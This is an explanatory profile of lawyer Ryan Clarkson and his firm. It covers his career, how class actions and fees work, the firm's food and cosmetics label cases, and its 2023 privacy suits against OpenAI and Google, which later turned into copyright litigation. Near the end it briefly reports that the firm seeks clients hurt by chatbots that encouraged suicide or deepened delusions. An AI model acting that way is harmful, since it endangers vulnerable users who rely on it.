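# Ryan Clarkson and the Clarkson Law Firm: from consumer class actions to lawsuits over AI

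## Who is Ryan Clarkson, and how did he come to found his firm?

Ryan Clarkson is an American lawyer who represents consumers and workers in lawsuits against large companies. He founded Clarkson Law Firm in 2014 and still runs it as managing partner from Malibu, California. The firm specialises in class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people with the same complaint. For years its cases concerned food labels, cosmetics and drugs. Then, on 28 June 2023, it sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Xie and Poritz (2023) reported in *Creator of buzzy ChatGPT is sued for vacuuming up ‘vast amounts’* that the suit mainly accused OpenAI of secretly scraping 300 billion words from the internet, including people's personal information, to train its models. More AI cases followed, including one over Apple's Siri assistant that the firm says settled for $250 million.

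Clarkson's move into AI lawsuits fits his background in consumer law. In a typical consumer class action, a big company has done a small wrong to a very large number of people, hardly any of whom would sue alone, and his complaint about chatbots was similar. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Faces Class Action Over How It Used People’s Data* (2023), the suit covered the comments, blog posts and family recipes of millions of internet users, and the firm had already brought large class actions over data breaches and false advertising. AI has since become prominent in his public image. Clarkson Law Firm's *Ryan Clarkson*, the biography on its website, lists "fraudulent uses of artificial intelligence" first among the things he has sued over. A different, undated version of the biography has much the same list without AI.

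### From defending car makers to suing companies

The State Bar of California licenses the state's lawyers and keeps a public record on each. Clarkson's record, *Ryan Jack Clarkson # 257074*, confirms his California admission date, law school, active licence and Malibu office, and lists no discipline. It omits his past employers and the years of his degrees, so readers have to rely on the firm's biography and Avvo's *Ryan Jack Clarkson*, an online directory profile based partly on what lawyers enter themselves, for those details.

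| When | Step | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | BA, University of Michigan | Clarkson Law Firm, Avvo |
| 2005 | Law degree, Michigan State University | Clarkson Law Firm, Avvo; the State Bar of California confirms the school but gives no year |
| 2005–2009 | Associate, Dykema Gossett | Avvo |
| 23 June 2008 | Admission in California | State Bar of California |
| 2009–2011 | Senior associate, Milstein Adelman | Avvo |
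| 2011–2014 | Managing partner, Red Law LLP | Avvo |
| 2014 onwards | Owner, Clarkson Law Firm | Clarkson Law Firm for his role, Avvo for the date |

Avvo's directory has at least one error. Its list of memberships puts him in the California bar from 2005 instead of 2008, though its licence section has the right year. The 2005 admission was in Michigan, as Super Lawyers' *Ryan J. Clarkson* confirms. The job dates are best taken as his own account of his career. They are probably right, but they are not independently recorded.

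In an interview on the firm's website, Clarkson Law Firm's *How Founder Ryan Clarkson Built a Law Firm for Underdogs*, Clarkson says he grew up in Wixom, a Detroit suburb centred on a Ford factory, and spent his first years as a lawyer representing the car industry. By Avvo's dates, he was then at Dykema, a national firm with deep roots in Michigan. Dykema (2025) reported that the legal news service Law360 had named it one of three "Michigan Powerhouses". When he did the job well, Clarkson recalls, "it often felt like I was denying someone justice". He describes changing sides as a return to his roots, since the companies he had been defending more or less ran his home town.

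He doesn't name a client or case that changed his mind, so the motive rests on his word. But his timeline of several years in corporate practice and then "a couple of years" at a class-action firm matches his four years at Dykema and two at Milstein Adelman. He says he had strong mentors at the second firm and learned "what to do and what not to do".

In the interview, Clarkson goes straight from the class-action firm to starting his own, "really small, with just a few cases". He doesn't mention Red Law, where, according to Avvo, he spent three years as managing partner. The directory has no description of that firm, no names of other partners and no reason for its end. In two Avvo reviews from early 2013, in the middle of those years, clients thank Clarkson for help against a landlord. One had faced an eviction problem, and the other got a deposit back without going to court. So at least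 some of his work then was on small disputes for individuals. Perhaps Red Law was the small start he remembers, and the firm of 2014 was a relaunch under his own name. That would reconcile the two accounts, but it is a guess, and neither account covers how one firm led to the other.

### How the firm grew

In an interview on the Clarkson Law Firm website, Clarkson says the new firm relied on word of mouth. His first hires were a paralegal and some law clerks, and he says the real growth began when Shireen joined him. Shireen Clarkson is the firm's co-founder, and Clarkson Law Firm's *Not Shying Away*, the summary of a podcast episode about her, dates their joint decision to found it to 2014, though in his account she arrived a little later. Either way, she was the more experienced California lawyer. Martindale's *Shireen Clarkson* gives 2005 as the year of her admission there, three years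 before his. She took up food law, which for her means cases about false labels, contaminated products and unapproved chemicals, and it remains central to her practice.

The firm hired many lawyers near the start of their careers. Clarkson says this was deliberate, because he likes fresh ideas. The lower cost of junior lawyers probably also helped, since the firm might wait years for its fee. One of the first associates, Bahar Sodaify, is now a partner who handles food and cosmetics cases.

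The firm later recruited lawyers with long records. Glenn Danas, previously a partner at Robins Kaplan, chairs the appellate and employment groups and has argued more than 60 appeals, according to Clarkson Law Firm. Timothy Giordano, the litigation chair, had worked at the large corporate firm Skadden Arps. The appellate group also hired a lawyer from a clerkship with the chief judge of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Christen L. Chapman*. A class-action firm has good reason to want such lawyers, because one ruling on a point of law can decide the claims of everyone in the class, and the losing side will often appeal it.

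Besides Malibu, Clarkson Law Firm lists offices in San Francisco, San Diego, Santa Barbara, Washington, Miami, Chicago, Detroit and New York. With 79 employees across nine addresses, some of the offices must be small. *Firm Profile*, from Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers in numbered bands with Band 1 at the top, shows the firm in Band 3 for plaintiffs' litigation in California in the 2025 guide. Chambers also ranks Clarkson in Band 3 for consumer class actions and Danas in Band 4 for appeals. These rankings are respectable but some way below the top, which is useful context for the firm's own claim that Clarkson is "leading the charge globally" on AI.

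### How a class action works, and who pays for it

A case of this kind begins as a proposed class action, filed by a few people on behalf of a class that no judge has yet approved. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss it. Judges often agree but let the plaintiffs file a corrected complaint, which lawyers call dismissal with leave to amend. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and the plaintiffs then ask for class certification, a ruling that lets the case proceed for the whole class. A judge grants it when the members' claims are similar enough to decide together, and also appoints class counsel, the lawyers who will represent the class.

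Once a court certifies a class, the company faces claims from everybody who bought the product, rather than from a handful of customers who may each have overpaid by a few dollars.

Class actions move slowly. In a 2020 suit over skincare labeled as containing collagen, Clarkson Law Firm won class certification only in April 2023. In a suit over Nestlé's boxed candy, the judge certified a class in April 2020 and gave final approval to a settlement in January 2022.

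A judge must approve class action settlements because most of the people they bind did not help negotiate them. The judge first gives preliminary approval if the terms look fair enough to put before the class. Class members then receive notice and can object before the judge decides on final approval. In a typical request for final approval, Block & Leviton, another plaintiffs' firm, asked the court to approve an $11 million cash payment, the plan for dividing it, the lawyers' fees and expenses, and an award to the lead plaintiff.

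The lawyers work for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers, so they get nothing if the client loses. Avvo lists Clarkson's rate as 33 to 40 percent. An injured person who hires the firm agrees to the rate by contract, but most members of a class have signed no agreement with the lawyers, so a judge has to approve the fee in a class settlement. The judge can set it as a percentage of the settlement fund. A one-third fee on a $3 million fund, for example, would take $1 million before class members were paid. The judge can also use the "lodestar", which is the hours worked multiplied by an hourly rate, or use either figure to check the other. In *Declaration of L. Timothy Fisher in Support of Plaintiffs Motion*, Fisher reported a lodestar of $486,122.50 for Bursor & Fisher's work on one case.

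Plaintiffs' lawyers often say that contingency fees discourage them from wasting time. Susman Godfrey, a firm that offers them, advertises that they "penalize busy-work". A lawyer on a fixed share does gain nothing by padding the hours, but a quick settlement for less money can pay the lawyer better per hour than a long fight for more. Most of the people who lose out aren't following the case, and the judge reviews the settlement partly to catch this.

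Much of this litigation in California relies on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a state statute that allows suits over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The "unlawful" category is broad because a plaintiff can sue under the UCL over a company's breach of another law. To establish that a practice is fraudulent, a plaintiff generally has to show that it was likely to deceive the public, which is easier than proving ordinary fraud. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and they can get their money back or an order to stop the practice, but not damages.

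Companies have tried to keep such cases out of court with contract terms that send each customer to private arbitration. In *McGill v. Citibank*, one of Danas's best-known wins, the California Supreme Court held that consumers cannot sign away their right under the state's consumer statutes to seek a public injunction, an order that protects the public at large. They can also seek one without a certified class. On its page *Class Action*, aimed at companies that need a defence, the law firm Manatt blames the costly suits on "an aggressive plaintiffs bar" and on the growing number of laws that let private parties sue.

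### What "public interest" means for a firm that earns fees

In *About Clarkson*, the Clarkson Law Firm calls itself "a public interest law firm", a phrase many people will associate with charities. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that litigates over digital rights, represents clients for free and collects fees only if a court awards them or a settlement includes them (Greene, 2025, *Declaration of David Greene in Support of Motion for Attorneys’ Fees*).

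Within a single case, Clarkson's arrangement is similar to the foundation's. Its contingency clients pay no fee up front, and in class actions its money also comes out of awards and settlements. But the foundation has to put any fees back into its mission, and donations can sustain it through cases that will never bring in money. Clarkson Law Firm is a private professional corporation whose owners can keep the profit, and fees from its winning cases have to cover the costs of the losing ones.

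So the label has to refer to what the cases achieve. The firm argues that its clients help set precedents and policies that protect other people. In Clarkson Law Firm's interview with him, for example, Clarkson says that manufacturers began to use containers that fit the contents after the firm's settlements over oversized food packaging, though he offers no figures. Some of the firm's work brings in no settlement money. Clarkson Law Firm reports that in August 2022 it submitted an amicus brief, an argument from someone who is not a party to the case, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the US Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs.

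### How Clarkson chooses cases

The firm weighs a possible case on its merits, its damages and what the podcast episode with Shireen Clarkson calls its "outrage factor". Any contingency lawyer would ask about the first two, because a weak claim will not survive a motion to dismiss and a small one will not cover the cost of bringing it. Outrage is more unusual as an open criterion. The firm has published no scoring system for it, and Ryan Clarkson seems to treat it as instinct. Clarkson Law Firm's *If It Makes Your Skin Crawl…*, its summary of the episode in which he is the guest, says he knows "in his gut" when a case is worth the fight. He also sees the courts as the last line of defence when legislators and regulators fail to act.

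Outrage draws press coverage and new plaintiffs, and the Clarksons count public pressure among their tools, along with litigation and research. It also suits Ryan Clarkson, who says he would have become a storyteller of some kind if he hadn't gone to law school, and who sees each case as a chance to tell a story. But a case can provoke outrage and still be weak by other measures. The Washington Post noted that Google and Facebook were also training their models on scraped data when the firm sued OpenAI. Clarkson told the paper he had picked OpenAI because "They're the company that ignited this AI arms race." Katherine Gardner, an intellectual-property lawyer whom the paper also interviewed, thought ordinary users would have great difficulty claiming any payment for their data.

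## What cases built the firm before it turned to AI?

The firm grew by bringing cases about what companies print on packages, and sometimes about the packages themselves. Few of its clients in these cases had suffered anything worse than a disappointing purchase. The legal theory is that a misleading label led them to buy a product they otherwise wouldn't have bought, or to pay more for it than they otherwise would have. Under that theory, they lost money when they bought the product, even if they enjoyed it.

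Besides the UCL, two California statutes cover such claims. The False Advertising Law prohibits misleading statements made to sell anything. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act lists 27 forbidden practices, including claims that goods have qualities or quantities they lack, and it allows damages as well as refunds. Judges ask whether a significant portion of shoppers, acting reasonably, could be misled. If the misleading feature would have mattered to a reasonable person, a court can infer that buyers relied on it. Without that inference, every member of the class might have to testify about what they were thinking when they bought the candy.

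### Half-empty candy boxes

In February 2017, buyers sued Nestlé USA over the cardboard "theater boxes" it used for Raisinets, Buncha Crunch and other candy. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Complaint* (2017), filed jointly with the firm Faruqi & Faruqi, alleged that about 48 percent of each box was empty. Jade Thomas, the lead plaintiff, had paid about $4 each for two boxes at a cinema in Berkeley. Cinemas often keep candy behind glass, so she could see the size of the box but couldn't read the net weight before paying. Supermarket shoppers could read the weight, but the lawyers argued that hardly anyone can picture how full a box will be from "3.5 ounces."

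This empty space is called slack fill in the trade. California allows it when it has a useful purpose, such as protecting the contents, suiting the packing machines or allowing for settling in transit. When it has no such purpose and the shopper can't see inside, state law treats the package as misleading. That helped the plaintiffs a good deal, because they could argue that lawmakers had already decided such space matters to buyers.

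Nestlé opposed class certification, arguing among other things that people who kept buying the candy knew how full the boxes were. In *Jade Thomas et al vs Nestle USA Inc* (2020), Judge Daniel Buckley of the Los Angeles County Superior Court answered that a repeat buyer might recover less money but could still recover for the first box. He thought some of Nestlé's criticisms of the plaintiffs' experts might be valid, but left them for trial. He certified a class of everyone who had bought the boxes in California for personal use since February 2013, and appointed both Clarksons, Bahar Sodaify and a Faruqi lawyer as class counsel.

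The case settled before trial for $3.7 million. The settlement covered buyers nationwide, and Ferrara, another candy company, was now part of the case. According to Top Class Actions (2021), a website that tracks such settlements, buyers without a receipt could claim up to $8, at 50 cents a box. That rate was an eighth of what Thomas had paid for a box she said was half empty. The companies denied any wrongdoing.

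Some readers told the site that they had received $10 or $20, more than the terms provided for, probably because the claims at 50 cents a box had not used up the money. A few also said that their cheques had bounced. Neither the site nor the firm's summary of the case gives the lawyers' fee.

### How much is a word on a label worth?

To win money for a class, the lawyers need a figure for what each buyer lost. They can't ask every buyer, so their experts often run a conjoint survey, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in one feature and in price. The experts use these choices to estimate how much people value the feature.

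The firm used a consumer survey in *Morales v. Kraft*, a case about fat-free cheddar that Kraft sold as "natural cheese" and that the plaintiffs said contained artificial colour. Anand Bodapati, a marketing professor at UCLA, showed California cheese buyers pictures of the packet with and without the words "natural cheese", alongside rival brands. Each person made 14 choices at varying prices. According to a summary of the court's ruling, *Morales v. Kraft Foods Group, Inc* (2017), 26 percent would pay over a dollar extra for the label, and the average was $0.747. At that average, the class would have lost $74,700 on sales of 100,000 packets.

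The judge admitted the survey as evidence over several objections from Kraft, but in June 2017 he decertified the class that was seeking money. Restitution in California returns what a company took from its customers, and the survey measured only what customers thought the label was worth. A shopper may value the word "natural" at 75 cents, but if Kraft charges the same for cheese without it, she has paid nothing extra for it. Charles Sipos, a partner at the law firm Perkins Coie, told Lye (2017), in *Judge's 'well-rounded decision' decertifies class action over Kraft cheese*, that Kraft had shown its "natural" products cost no more than the others.

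A week after the ruling, Ryan Clarkson asked the judge to certify a new class that would seek punitive damages and an order against the label. Lye reported no decision on that request by August, and the newest item on Law360's page of news about the case, *Claudia Morales et al v. Kraft Foods Group, Inc. et al*, is from June 2017. The firm still advertises the case as a "California certified class action", which was true from 2015 to 2017. It doesn't mention the decertification or a settlement. Since it gives the settlement amount for most of its other food and cosmetics cases, the cheese buyers may well have received no money.

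Nestlé later raised a related objection, that the candy survey left out companies' costs of making and selling the product. Judge Buckley accepted that a more accurate model might exist but thought this one good enough for certification. The survey helped to certify a damages class in state court three years after the same kind of evidence had failed to support one in federal court.

### Collagen, citric acid and bedsheets

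The firm's larger label settlements came from drinks and skincare. Celsius sold energy drinks labelled "No Preservatives" that contained citric acid. The *Hezi v Celsius Settlement Agreement* (2023) traces the dispute to a suit filed in Los Angeles in March 2019, followed by one in New York in 2021. Celsius said it used the acid only for flavour, according to MediaPost's *Celsius Energy Drink Brand Agrees To Pay $7.8M For 'No Preservatives' Claim*. No court decided who was right. In April 2023 a judge approved a $7.8 million settlement, and Celsius agreed to change its labelling.

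Dr. Dennis Gross Skincare had a line called "C + Collagen" that contained no collagen. According to HBW Insight's *Dr. Dennis Gross Skincare Will Pay $9.2M To Settle ‘C+Collagen’ Class Action*, the company argued in its defence that the packaging also had the word "vegan" and that the ingredients included "Collagen Amino Acids". Collagen comes from animals, so a vegan cream can't contain any, but only shoppers who know this would understand what "vegan" implied. The company also argued that the court would have to examine each buyer's understanding of the name. A commentary on the ruling, *court certifies “C+Collagen” class* (2023), explains that this argument failed because the federal appeals court had already held that plaintiffs don't need evidence that consumers all read a label the same way.

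Dr. Dennis Gross Skincare settled for $9.2 million and agreed to drop the disputed label. Bloomberg Law's *Dr. Dennis Gross Skincare Inks $9.2 Million Collagen Settlement* (2024) reported that buyers would get $50 for each product. That was 100 times the settlement rate for a box of candy. Final approval came on 31 October 2024, according to Top Class Actions (2024), more than a year after the firm sued OpenAI.

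The firm has continued its consumer work since then, and in 2026 it helped win an appeal that also depended on how much a shopper can be expected to know. Alexander Panelli had bought cotton sheets at Target labeled as 800 thread count. A laboratory counted 288, and Panelli claimed that 600 or more was physically impossible in pure cotton. The trial judge reasoned that no sensible shopper would believe an impossible claim and dismissed the case with prejudice. Two other firms represented Panelli at that stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Target Defeats 800-Thread Count Bed Sheet Deception Class Action*. Clarkson Law Firm's *Ninth Circuit Revives Thread Count Class Action Against Target* names the firm's lawyer Christen Chapman as counsel in the appeal.

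The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the dismissal in April 2026. Judge De Alba wrote in *Panelli v. Target Corporation* (2026) that shoppers have to look for further clues only if a label is ambiguous, which a thread count isn't. Most people know that nobody can control where bees forage, so they shouldn't expect honey from a single kind of flower, but they know much less about weaving. The State of California, which supported Panelli, pointed out that under the trial judge's rule a shop could safely sell 288-count sheets as 800-count, while a competitor that called the same sheets 500-count could be liable. The ruling revives the suit, but Target can still contest the laboratory's count.

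### Do the lawyers do better than the buyers?

Cary Silverman, a lawyer at Shook Hardy & Bacon, is one of the best-known critics of slack-fill suits. In the ABA Journal's 2018 article *Candy and snack companies sued for packages with empty space*, he said that anyone can go to a supermarket and shake a box, and "if it rattles, that's a lawsuit." Clarkson argued the opposite in the complaint against Nestlé, that a buyer learns nothing from shaking the box. In a report for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute, Silverman and a colleague counted 10 slack-fill suits in 2013 and 2014 and 65 in the next two years, according to Shook Hardy & Bacon. Silverman is clearly not a neutral source, since the Chamber represents business.

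Some judges have been unimpressed too. One in Missouri ruled for Hershey after the plaintiff testified that he had bought its candy hundreds of times, knowing the boxes were 30 to 40 percent empty. BCLP's *New York Court Takes Critical View of Slack Fill Claims* (2018) quotes a New York decision about slack fill that contains the phrase "embarrassing level of mathematical illiteracy".

Silverman's example of an exorbitant fee came from a Clarkson case, separate from the Nestlé one. The firm had sued Ferrara over Jujyfruits and other boxed candy, and planned to ask for $750,000 in fees. Judge Vince Chhabria awarded $625,000, or 25 percent, in the *Amended Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018). For the firm's Celsius settlement, Kroll (2023), a company that administers settlements, published the main figures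 from the ruling, which show how the money was divided.

| | Ferrara candy, 2018 | Celsius drinks, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $2.5 million | $7.8 million |
| Lawyers' fees | $625,000 | $2.6 million |
| Lawyers' expenses | $102,172 | $242,000 |
| Administration | $522,000 plus postage | Not in Kroll's summary |
| Claims | 84,920 | 245,828 valid, of 906,539 |
| Average left for each claim | About $15 | About $20, before administration |

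The averages are calculated on the assumption that all the costs came out of the fund. On these numbers, the buyers as a group received roughly twice what the lawyers received in fees, so the criticism in its strict form is wrong about both cases. It is more persuasive about the buyers who never claimed. They got nothing and, unless they opted out, lost the right to sue. Ferrara's settlement notice appeared in *Soap Opera Digest* and the *National Enquirer*, among other places, and online ads for it were shown about 112 million times, more than a thousand times for every claim.

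If unclaimed settlement money goes back to the company, the lawyers' fee can easily exceed what the buyers receive. The Dennis Gross settlement did not allow the company to take back unclaimed money.

In April 2021 a judge refused preliminary approval for the firm's settlement with Bayer over "mineral-based" sunscreen. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022) lists the reasons, including a poor justification for the fees and administrative costs and no explanation of how the parties were related to the organisation that was to receive some of the money. The firm says it later won final approval for a $2.25 million deal. In the Ferrara case, Judge Chhabria held back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers reported how many cheques people had cashed.

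Clarkson defends the fees by pointing to the cost of experts and the risk of earning nothing. He defends the suits themselves as a way to keep packaging honest, and the Ferrara settlement supports this. The original complaint put the empty space in a Jujyfruits box at 41 percent, according to Truth in Advertising's *Ferrara Candies*, and Ferrara agreed to fill its boxes to at least 75 percent. If the box stayed the same size, every later customer gets at least 27 percent more candy. This seems a better argument for the case than a $15 cheque, but it doesn't apply to every settlement. Top Class Actions described only cash payments in the Nestlé deal.

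Edgar Dworsky, a consumer advocate, defended consumer class actions by telling the ABA Journal that nobody would pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to fight Procter & Gamble over a dollar or two.

### The firm's records and firsts

An older version of the firm's biography of Clarkson credits him with "the largest ever slack-fill settlement in U.S. history". The biggest packaging settlement among the firm's listed cases is Nestlé's, at $3.7 million. But StarKist, the tuna company, had agreed to provide $8 million in cash and $4 million in vouchers in a case that Shook Hardy & Bacon discusses among the slack-fill suits. The firm could reply that tuna cans differ from oversized boxes, but that is harder to argue now that it claims the record for "fraudulent packaging", a broader category.

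The current biography also claims records for "free-from" food labels and false collagen claims, presumably for the Celsius and Dennis Gross cases. Both records may be real, but the categories are so narrow that they must include few cases.

Clarkson Law Firm says Clarkson intervened in a case over Hydroxycut, a weight-loss supplement, bringing new parties into a suit others had started. It says he and his co-counsel raised the settlement more than tenfold, to a total value of $10 million. If so, this may be the clearest example of his work getting buyers more than they would otherwise have received, though "total value" need not mean cash.

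The firm's drug cases are about physical injury. Clarkson represents dozens of people who say they have permanent nerve damage from fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes Levaquin, Cipro and Avelox. The only evidence that he was the first lawyer in the country to take up such claims is the firm's own statement. Most entries in its list of cases include a court and a case number, but this one has neither, and it includes no date, verdict or settlement.

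### Privacy cases before OpenAI

The firm's early privacy work is harder to trace than its label cases. The Washington Post credited it with large data-breach class actions before the OpenAI suit, and the older biography lists data breaches among Clarkson's subjects but gives no example. The only data-breach suit in the current list, against Keenan & Associates over financial and medical records, dates from February 2024. The list is only a selection, so the firm may have brought many earlier privacy suits but chosen to feature cases about candy, cheese and collagen instead.

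## Why did the firm sue OpenAI and Google in 2023, and what became of the suits?

The firm filed its 157-page *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 28 June, and Clarkson signed it himself. The complaint also names Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, as a defendant. It identifies the 16 plaintiffs only by their initials because, the firm explained, people in other suits against the same companies had received death threats.

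The first plaintiff, P.M., is a software engineer in California. He had used Twitter since about 2011, posted photos of his children on Instagram, used dating sites and answered other programmers' technical questions on Stack Overflow. He believed that OpenAI had used all of this to train its models, and he worried that a product built partly on his answers might one day replace him. Another plaintiff, K.S., was a six-year-old in Florida who asked ChatGPT questions through a microphone and made art with it.

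### Can a company steal what people have posted in public?

According to the complaint, OpenAI collected personal data by scraping the web, which affected anyone who had ever posted anything online, and by gathering information from its own users. The complaint counted people who used ChatGPT through other companies' products, such as Snapchat and Slack, among those users.

The scraping was harder to present as a legal wrong, because P.M. had published much of the material himself. The firm answered that people share things online for limited purposes. In the firm's announcement, *Class Action Challenges OpenAI on Privacy*, partner Timothy Giordano said OpenAI had gathered "previously obscure" data about millions of people. An old dating profile or a programming tip reveals little by itself, but the lawyers argued that someone who collected fifteen years of such material could imitate a person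 and predict what they would do next.

The complaint makes 15 claims. Two of the main ones, under federal and Californian wiretapping laws, cover only people who used the products. For everyone else, the firm used an anti-hacking law, the UCL, invasion of privacy and several claims that treat data as property, including larceny and conversion, the civil wrong of treating someone else's belongings as your own.

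The lawyers needed a court to accept Giordano's claim that "our data is our property." The UCL's requirement of lost money or property was an obstacle, because people still have the tweets that OpenAI copied. The conversion claim nonetheless alleges that the companies "have not returned" the information. The more plausible version of the argument is that personal data has a market price and people lost the chance to sell theirs.

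P.M. also couldn't check whether his posts were in the training data. Only OpenAI knew what it had used, so the lawyers had to make that part of the case on "information and belief", the usual legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but can't yet prove.

### Extinction warnings and a request for a freeze

The complaint opens by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that creating AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the underlying technology, who feared that machines would take control.

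Some of this material is weaker than it looks. The complaint compares AI to a plane that "over half" of surveyed experts think has at least a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. The article quoted in its footnote says half, not over half, and the 10 percent chance it reports covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The complaint also cites a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a sign of the company's disregard for risk. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

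Clarkson himself criticized the companies' haste at the time, saying that OpenAI and Microsoft admitted they didn't fully understand the technology and that "They've released it into the world anyway". This criticism is easier to defend than a forecast of extinction, but it doesn't fit the 15 claims much better. The closest is failure to warn, which usually concerns dangerous products, but even for that claim, the injuries in the complaint are lost privacy and the spread of misinformation.

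The danger of AI had more bearing on the remedies the firm sought. It asked for a temporary freeze on commercial access to the companies' AI products and on the products' commercial development until OpenAI and Microsoft met "some or all" of a list of conditions. An independent "AI Council" would approve each use of the products in advance, and anyone could opt out of data collection. The companies would have to delete or pay for the data they had taken, or delete the algorithms built on it. They would also have to add safety measures to stop the products from surpassing human intelligence. A judge would have had to decide what this required and whether OpenAI had done it.

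The firm also wanted a fund, financed by an unspecified percentage of gross revenue, to pay people "data dividends". According to the complaint, the companies had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from the data of hundreds of millions of people, so the first payments would have been tiny. For example, 10% of $500 million divided among 250 million people is 20 cents each. A claim under New York law was potentially worth far more because it sought at least $50 a person. If the class included two million New Yorkers, that would be at least $100 million.

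### Dropped, replaced and dismissed

The plaintiffs dropped the June suit against OpenAI on 15 September 2023, after eleven weeks, and reserved the right to sue again, according to Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023). The docket entry in Law360's *P.M. et al v. OpenAI LP et al* (2023) lists that suit as number 3:23-cv-03199, before Judge Trina Thompson. The better-known dismissal, in May 2024, was in a successor case, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, number 3:23-cv-04557. That case went to Judge Vince Chhabria, who had awarded the firm its fee in the Ferrara candy case.

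Morgan & Morgan, a very large personal-injury firm, helped Clarkson the second time. *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers* (Hughes, 2024) identifies the plaintiffs as software engineers. Clarkson may have wanted a bigger ally against two of the world's richest technology companies, but this is a guess.

The new complaint had grown to 204 pages. Chhabria dismissed it on 24 May 2024 in a two-page ruling. As Brittain (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*, he found it so full of distracting allegations that he could hardly judge whether the legal claims were adequate. One of his examples was a discussion of copyright that ran for more than three pages, although the complaint made no copyright claim. The first complaint had not made one either, but it referred to the theft of "private and copyrighted information", and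 Law360 summarised it as a suit about copyright and privacy.

Chhabria did not decide whether scraping personal data is legal. He let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, and Clarkson said they would do so "with the requested precision and brevity". It is unclear whether they did or how the case formally ended, but neither suit took ChatGPT offline.

### Should a judge be making AI policy?

Chhabria objected to the complaint's length, but his deeper objection was that a courtroom is not "a town hall meeting," even though he accepted that AI might raise serious worries for society. The complaint he dismissed included UCL claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024), so even that broad statute had not made the firm's policy complaints easier for a court to hear.

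There are practical reasons for his view. A judge hears from the parties about a particular injury. By the firm's count, more than 100 million people had registered for the products it wanted to freeze, and few of them would have had any say. The AI Council would have acted as a regulator without a statute, whereas a legislature can consult widely, give a regulator a budget and change the rules when they work badly.

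Clarkson argued, as he usually does, that the courts have to step in when nobody else does. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Harm*, an undated page on the firm's website, criticizes a "regulatory vacuum" that it says is harming children. The OpenAI complaint had drawn a historical comparison, with footnotes on leaded petrol, thalidomide and asbestos, which companies sold widely before the harm became clear. The comparison is reasonable as a warning but less helpful as a model for a lawsuit, because people who sued over thalidomide or asbestos had already been injured, while nobody in the OpenAI case had been harmed by a superintelligent machine.

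The cases the firm seeks on its later page are closer to the older kind. It invites calls from people who have been hurt, or whose relatives have been hurt, by chatbots that encouraged suicide or deepened delusions. A judge can examine such an injury, and a failure-to-warn claim fits it much better than it fits the scraping of tweets.

Others have since returned to the broader approach. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the leading AI developers under California's unfair competition law, citing company leaders' own warnings, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

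### How the Google suit became a copyright case

The firm sued Google on 11 July 2023, thirteen days after the first OpenAI complaint, and the Google suit has lasted much longer. Four days after Chhabria's ruling, Google's lawyers sent it to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who was handling their case. By 6 June 2024 she had dismissed the Google complaint too, without waiting for the hearing planned for September. Her order cited Chhabria's concerns and the overlap between the two cases in plaintiffs, lawyers and claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status report on all 24 copyright lawsuits v. AI companies* (2024). She gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file a new version.

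That website tracks copyright suits against AI developers and already listed the case, so copyright must have been part of it by then. Copyright soon became the main issue. In December 2024 the plaintiffs filed a *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024) that combined the suit with one brought by visual artists the previous April. Judge Eumi Lee is hearing the joint case, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, in San Jose.

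Copyright suited the facts better than privacy because authors and artists can object to copying even when their work is public. The lawyers no longer had to argue that public posts were private. But Americans generally have to register a work before they can sue over it, and hardly anyone registers a comment or a family recipe, so most of the internet users on whose behalf the firm sued in 2023 probably have little to gain from the Google case now.

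Copyright law also gave Google a defence, fair use, that doesn't apply to privacy claims. Fair use allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as whether the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. AI companies argue that training transforms the work and doesn't harm its market. *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026), from Morrison Foerster, a law firm with many technology clients, describes judges as moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative".

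The rulings are less favourable to the companies than that suggests. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarised three of them. In a case against Anthropic, the judge found that training was fair use but that building a library from pirated books was not. In a case brought by authors against Meta, Chhabria thought that training would usually not be fair use, but found for Meta because the plaintiffs' lawyers had argued badly. A Delaware judge ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to build a rival legal search tool. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, in The Rio Times, reports that an appeals court agreed with that ruling in September 2026 but distinguished the tool from generative AI.

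So the public availability of text doesn't settle the matter. How a company obtained its copies and whether the lawyers can prove harm to the market may be more important.

### Which works, and whose?

The plaintiffs in the Google case must define their class before they can argue about fair use for the whole class. In April 2025, Judge Lee struck out their first definition as "fail-safe", which means that nobody could tell who belonged to the class without first deciding who had a winning claim. If Google won, the class would be empty and the result would bind no one. *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v Google in AI lawsuit* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the definition she suggested instead, which would cover anyone living in the United States who owned the US copyright in a work Google had used for training.

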